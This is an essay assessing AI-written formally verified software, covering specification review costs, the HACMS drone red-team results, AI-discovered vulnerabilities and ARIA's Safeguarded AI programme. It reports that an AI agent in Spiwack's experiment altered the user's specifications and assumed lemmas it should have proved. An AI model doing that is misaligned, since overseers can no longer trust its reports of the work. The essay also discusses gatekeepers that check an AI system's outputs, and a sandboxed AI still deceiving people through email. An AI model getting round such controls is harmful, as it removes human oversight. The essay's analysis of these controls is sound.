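If people have to review specifications, the amount they have to read matters a great deal. In *Lean Atlas*, Yanahama and Sannai (2026) measured this amount for six Lean projects, using a tool that has no connection with Atlas Computing. The tool lists everything in the project that a theorem depends on, then drops whatever only the proof uses. Reviewers can safely skip a badly stated lemma inside the proof, because Lean still checks that the theorem follows. Definitions used in the theorem itself stay on the list, because a badly chosen one changes what the theorem means.

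| Project | Average reduction in items to review | Range across theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 99% | 99.1–99.7% |
| Carleson's theorem (Fourier series) | 96.2% | 88.1–99.7% |
| Brownian motion | 94.4% | 89.1–99.0% |
| Physics library | 69.0% | 37.0–96.0% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (an earlier, human-led project) | 59.8% | 30.4–96.8% |
| XMSS (digital signatures) | 27.3% | 11.1–51.1% |

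The list shrank from 1,963 items to five for one version of Carleson's theorem, but only from nine to eight for one of the XMSS theorems. Yanahama and Sannai count items, not reading time, and one difficult definition may take longer to read than fifty easy ones. They also compare specifications with proofs, while an engineer would want to compare them with code. Still, the cryptographic project did worst because its theorems are about many special-purpose definitions, and most software is probably more like that project than like the prime number theorem.

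The other examples suggest when reading the specification instead of the code saves work. SymCrypt has one specification of ML-KEM but separate fast versions of the code for different processors, so a reviewer can read one simple description instead of several complicated programs. A specification of sorting doesn't describe how to sort, so it stays short however complex the algorithm is. But in Tan's area example, the specification and the program are the same formula, so reading the specification saves no work.

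### Other explanations of what is holding verification back

Mike Dodds, in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), thinks specifications have a more basic problem than the effort of writing them. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels have clear boundaries, and people agree about what they should do. With a good specification, he argues, verifying such a system is "not difficult, merely expensive", and AI can presumably deal with the expense. But nobody can say precisely what a web browser is, and Dodds suspects that most software cannot be specified precisely and coherently. The successes above fit his view well. People can still specify parts of a browser, or prove a general property such as the absence of memory errors, without defining what a browser is.

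Another Galois essay, *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, puts more of the blame on tools. There are dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of the C language, and each proof assistant has its own conventions. Suppose one team proves a kernel correct in Isabelle and another proves a cryptographic library correct in Lean. A product that contains both is not verified as a whole, because no theorem covers how they interact. Cheaper proofs would produce more verified components without verifying the interactions between them. Galois wants shared descriptions of languages and hardware, and names CSLib as a start.

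This is a strong argument about whole systems. The Signal team avoided part of the problem by working directly on machine code, so people don't have to trust the compiler or the programming language. But the team needed a description of the processor's instructions instead, and somebody has to make sure that description is right. Much of what Galois wants built is therefore also specifications, written once for a language or a chip and then shared.

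The most direct challenge to Miyazono's workflow comes from Spiwack (2026), who tried it. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, an article for the software consultancy Tweag, he set out to write only specifications and let an AI agent produce nearly all the code and proofs. He chose a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. The work took much less time than writing the program and proofs by hand would have, but he thinks he would have finished sooner by writing only the program.

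Specification was one reason. The solver's main invariant ran to about 50 lines, and he left parts out. Each time, he found out only after the agent had spent a long while proving something or failing to. The parser and the command-line interface had no real specification. The specifications he did write didn't cover speed, and the agent would slow a program down if that made a proof easier, so he still had to read the code carefully. The agent also changed his specifications and assumed lemmas it should have proved.

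Generating proofs was also expensive for him. He often used up a week's allowance of AI time in under two days, and he guesses that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the code. In his project, people spent their time on specifications and the AI time went to proofs, so the bottleneck depends on whether human time or AI time is scarcer.

This was one small experiment by one person, as Spiwack acknowledges, and his employer sells programming expertise. He also found that agents were good at repairing proofs after a change and at producing counterexamples when a statement was false. Miyazono's plan needs both abilities. The comparison with unverified code also leaves out the consequences of later bugs. Still, if a program's failures would do little harm, his result is a good reason to write it without formal verification.

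The WireGuard project could settle part of the disagreement. Galois is using Rocq with mature tools for C, while Math, Inc. is attempting the same proof in Lean with newer tools. If only Galois succeeds, the state of the tools matters more than the ability of the AI. We will learn less about specification from the project, because WireGuard already has a published protocol.

A better test would use a program that isn't based on a standard, such as a hospital's booking system. One team would write specifications and let AI do the rest, while another used the same AI to write and test code in the usual way. Both would record their hours, and outsiders would look for faults in the results. If Tolmach and Klaus are right, the first team will spend most of its time on specifications, and most of the remaining faults will be in them. If incompatible tools are the main obstacle, the team will spend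 most of its time connecting them, and the faults will be where verified parts meet. If the second team finishes sooner with no more faults than the first, Spiwack's doubts apply well beyond his SAT solver.

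## How far verified software reduces the risks from AI

Miyazono argues that verified software would make cyberattacks less effective, including those that AI makes easier, and that specifications could limit what AI systems output more generally, in fields such as biochemistry. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger, and the best of it comes from an American military research programme.

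### The HACMS programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2011 to 2016. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the programme's work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. A red team of professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking the unmodified vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They could take over the quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and then sending their own commands.

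The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, which came to about 80,000 lines, and proved three things about it:

- It is memory safe, which rules out attacks that work by reading or overwriting memory the program should not touch.
- It drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- It eventually acts on every well-formed message with valid credentials that reaches it.

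The red team got another six weeks, with the source code and all the design documents, and failed to break in wirelessly.

In the next, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide one computer on each vehicle into two partitions. One held the verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other ran ordinary Linux and, on the quadcopter, unverified camera software. The red team began with administrator access to the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera software, but in six weeks they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. In *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, recalled a later test in which the red team attacked the helicopter with two pilots on board. She said the camera partition kept crashing and restarting, but the pilots could not tell the difference from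 flying the normal helicopter.

This is strong evidence, because the same kind of attack had succeeded before the changes. The quadcopter is the weaker case, since it originally had no security, and requiring credentials would probably have stopped the first takeover without any proofs. The helicopter is stronger evidence, because Boeing's engineers had been surprised that anyone could get into the original. Still, the attackers were people working without today's AI models.

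Atlas Computing's briefing overstates the result by saying that the red team had "physical access". Fisher and colleagues excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. The red team had administrator access to part of the software, although a later demonstration did include malware that a disloyal mechanic might load.

HACMS also got its results without verifying everything. Its researchers isolated the unverified code, and for much of the rest they relied on languages that guarantee memory safety, which is far easier than proving a program fully correct. This helps Miyazono's case, because protecting most critical systems may not require proofs about most of their code.

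### Rewriting critical software

Fisher compares today's software to a house with its doors and windows open. She thinks AI will soon be able to rewrite critical code to a much higher standard, and that the main obstacle is motivation. People fixed the two-digit dates in old programs before 2000, but they had a deadline. She expects that if society went "all in" on fixing software, almost all remaining vulnerabilities would soon come from hardware and people.

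Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's work on formal methods and appeared on the same podcast, pointed out that when AI translates an old program into a safer language, the old program can serve as the specification. This would avoid much of the work of writing specifications, and proving two programs equivalent is one of the easier jobs in the field. But an exact equivalent also keeps the old program's design mistakes, such as a login page that accepts a blank password.

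Cook also doubts that people would use all of the gains for safety. He thinks we drive faster because cars are safer, and he remembers a company that dropped a protection from its operating system because some games ran slowly. His scepticism is notable because Amazon sells tools based on these methods.

### Has AI favoured attackers?

Atlas warned in early 2024 that slow patching would favour attackers once AI could write exploits. Something close to this happened in October 2026. An OpenAI model found a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranked it among the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far. Details leaked while researchers were rushing to patch the flaw, and attempted exploits surged (Booth, 2026, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*).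 Some website operators took their sites offline, according to *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (EconoTimes, 2026).

So Atlas was right about the delay. But the company that found the flaw wanted it fixed, and Booth's headline describes a disaster that could have happened. The episode is good evidence that slow patching is dangerous but weaker evidence that attackers are winning overall.

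The patching itself takes engineers away from other work. Holmes, in *'Nobody's Ready'*, describes a software company whose chief executive told about 30 engineers to drop everything and work on security. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) notes that rushing to patch flaws found by AI can also cause glitches. Microsoft traced a global email outage in mid-November 2026 partly to a hidden defect in a network fix, though the AP report doesn't connect that fix to AI.

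Atlas's other prediction, that AI would make hacking skills easier to acquire, has held up well. Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours (*I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). More than 40,000 websites used the plugin.

Some verification specialists conclude that patching cannot work. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that attackers need only one good bug while defenders have to find them all. Galois, which sells formal verification and worked on HACMS, cites Mozilla's use of AI to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

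The Mozilla figure could also support the opposite conclusion. Firefox contains a finite number of bugs, and if AI finds them faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually have few left to use. We would learn a lot by seeing whether Mozilla's monthly count falls. The delay before a fix is installed also varies. Firefox normally updates itself, but a fix for PHP has no effect until each site's operator installs it.

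Verification would have prevented the PHP emergency only if somebody had verified the affected code before release. PHP is old and large, and Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code because specialists have to work out afterwards what it was meant to do. Isolating PHP code would help less than isolating the helicopter's camera software did in HACMS. The helicopter could fly without its camera, but a website's PHP code often handles the data that attackers want.

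A small verified component in front of old equipment may be more practical. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall to protect connections between two points on the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly use such connections instead of dedicated wires. The equipment behind the firewall could stay as it is, but the firewall would not stop an attacker already inside.

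### Attacks that proofs do not stop

Even a perfect proof does not protect software against an attacker with stolen credentials. For example, researchers proved that the HACMS quadcopter acts on any well-formed command with valid credentials. It would therefore carry out commands from a thief who had the operator's keys, or a harmful command that someone had tricked the operator into sending.

A specification can still limit the damage. The HACMS researchers later gave the helicopter a verified geofence, which overrides other behaviour to keep it inside a set area. Someone with stolen keys could still misuse the helicopter within that area, but could not fly it to another city.

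Other attacks succeed because a proof's assumptions are false. Fisher and colleagues describe how the researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. The few in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. CompCert's verified middle stages had none of the bugs he found in those stages of every other compiler. The bugs that remain in verified software therefore tend to be at the edges of what the proofs cover, which helps in deciding where to test.

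Verification can also miss properties that nobody thought to specify. Cook imagines a tool that can answer any question about a program with complete reliability. Someone could ask it 5,000 questions and like all the answers, and the next question might still reveal a serious problem. Even a familiar requirement, such as encrypting all data "at rest", can leave something out. Cook asks whether data that circulates endlessly around a network and never reaches a disk counts as at rest. If the specification covers only disks, that data may have no protection.

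Atlas's briefing does not estimate what share of attacks depend on software bugs, so it is hard to say how much safer widespread verification would make us. If bugs became scarce, attackers would put more effort into stealing passwords and deceiving staff, and AI can help with both.

### Specifying what AI systems may output

Miyazono's broader claim draws on guaranteed-safe AI, the approach behind Dalrymple's programme. Dalrymple and colleagues set out the design in a 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Besides the AI system, it requires:

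- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks that the output meets the specification according to the world model

Suppose an AI system controls the water level in a reservoir, which is h metres. The specification says that h must never exceed 10. In the world model, rain adds w metres each hour, where w is between 0 and 1, and the controller adds or drains u metres, so the next level is h + u + w.

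The AI system proposes the rule u = (8 − h)/2, which drains the reservoir when the level h is above 8 and fills it when h is below 8. The next level is then h/2 + 4 + w. If h is at most 10, the next level is at most 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so a reservoir that starts within the limit stays within it forever. The verifier only has to check this short argument.

But if a storm adds 2 metres in an hour, a reservoir at 10 metres rises to 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 metres and overflows. The proof is still valid, but the world model was wrong about the rain. More realistic specifications allow for uncertainty. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan for ARIA's programme, includes one kind that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

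Atlas Computing proposed a competition in forecasting toxicity to show that people could write useful specifications for biochemistry too. The model was CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. A list of bioactivity parameters, which measure what a substance does in living things, would serve as the specification language. A specification might set a limit for each parameter, and an AI system designing a drug would have to supply evidence that its molecule stayed within those limits.

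Such a competition could produce a very useful screening test, but a forecast is much weaker than a proof. If the forecasts caught 99% of toxic molecules, an AI system that proposed 1,000 toxic ones would still get about ten past them. The forecasts would also miss any kind of harm not on the list.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objection

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained Hypothesis, a software testing tool with about a million users, doubts that this approach can extend to the physical world. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he likes formal verification but that many papers promise too much.

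One of his arguments is that verification tools can't usefully handle AI models themselves, because even a small language model has billions of parameters. Researchers can simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he thinks this makes their conclusions irrelevant. The argument mostly doesn't apply to Atlas's plan, which is to check what the AI system produces rather than the model itself.

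His argument about world models is harder to answer. Even with a proof about a world model, he says, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans. He thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry.

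This objection seems right about biology, and it is a serious problem for Atlas's biochemistry plan if the aim is a guarantee. It is weaker for engineered systems, because people already have good models of reservoirs and power grids and can measure where those models fail.

Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, but he objects to treating it as a substitute for other safety work or for generally capable AI. He argues that ordinary software will not beat machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep building general systems and somebody will have to deal with their risks. He adds that limiting AI to being a tool would not last long, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by asking it in a loop for the best next action, expressed as commands for a robot.

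Miyazono agrees with more of this than the talk's title might suggest. In its founding announcement, Atlas called external safeguards "very complementary" to encoding human values in AI systems. It also argued that partial progress would produce tools that help people oversee and review what AI produces. The disagreement is over Atlas's hope, stated in its briefing, that such tools would draw research away from risky general systems. That hasn't happened, and many of the recent proofs have come from general-purpose models such as Claude.

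The argument for partial progress has held up better. Cook describes an Amazon product that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies. AI translates the policies into formal rules, and a person reviews examples of what the rules imply. When the chatbot answers a question, AI translates the exchange into logic several times, and a theorem prover checks that the translations agree. The product then tests the answer against the rules. Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99%. The translations can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove they are correct, but the product is useful without a mathematical model of the physical world.

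Formal methods could also help confine an AI system to a sandbox, as both Fisher and Cook suggest. A proof might show that the system cannot reach files outside the sandbox. But if the sandbox lets the system send emails, the system can still deceive the people who read them.

Better tools might also increase risk, although Atlas hoped they would only reduce it. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use ARIA's open-source tools to train more capable models. He calls this a "win-win" because better models would make the tools more valuable, but it also means safety tools can speed up the development of general AI.

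### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI for the Safeguarded AI programme, but cancelled that part of the programme in November 2025. Ammann, who then took over as director, published a thesis in May 2026 that commits the money to tools for modelling, specification and proof. Dalrymple explained in 2025 that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

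The move supports Miyazono's prediction that AI would take over much of the specialists' work, as well as his interest in specification tools. As machines write more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people have to review, and part of the programme aims to help people review these. Cybersecurity is now the programme's first application, with HACMS as its main precedent.

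The revision is worse news for the idea of limiting AI systems in general. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme has turned to making society more resilient. This political judgement does not show that gatekeepers would fail technically. ARIA still funds research on modelling physical systems and hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices.

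ARIA has also not shown that its approach works at scale. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and in May 2026 it still had money to allocate for applications. Ammann lists how much work AI agents can take over as an open question, because the answer depends partly on how aligned and reliable they are.
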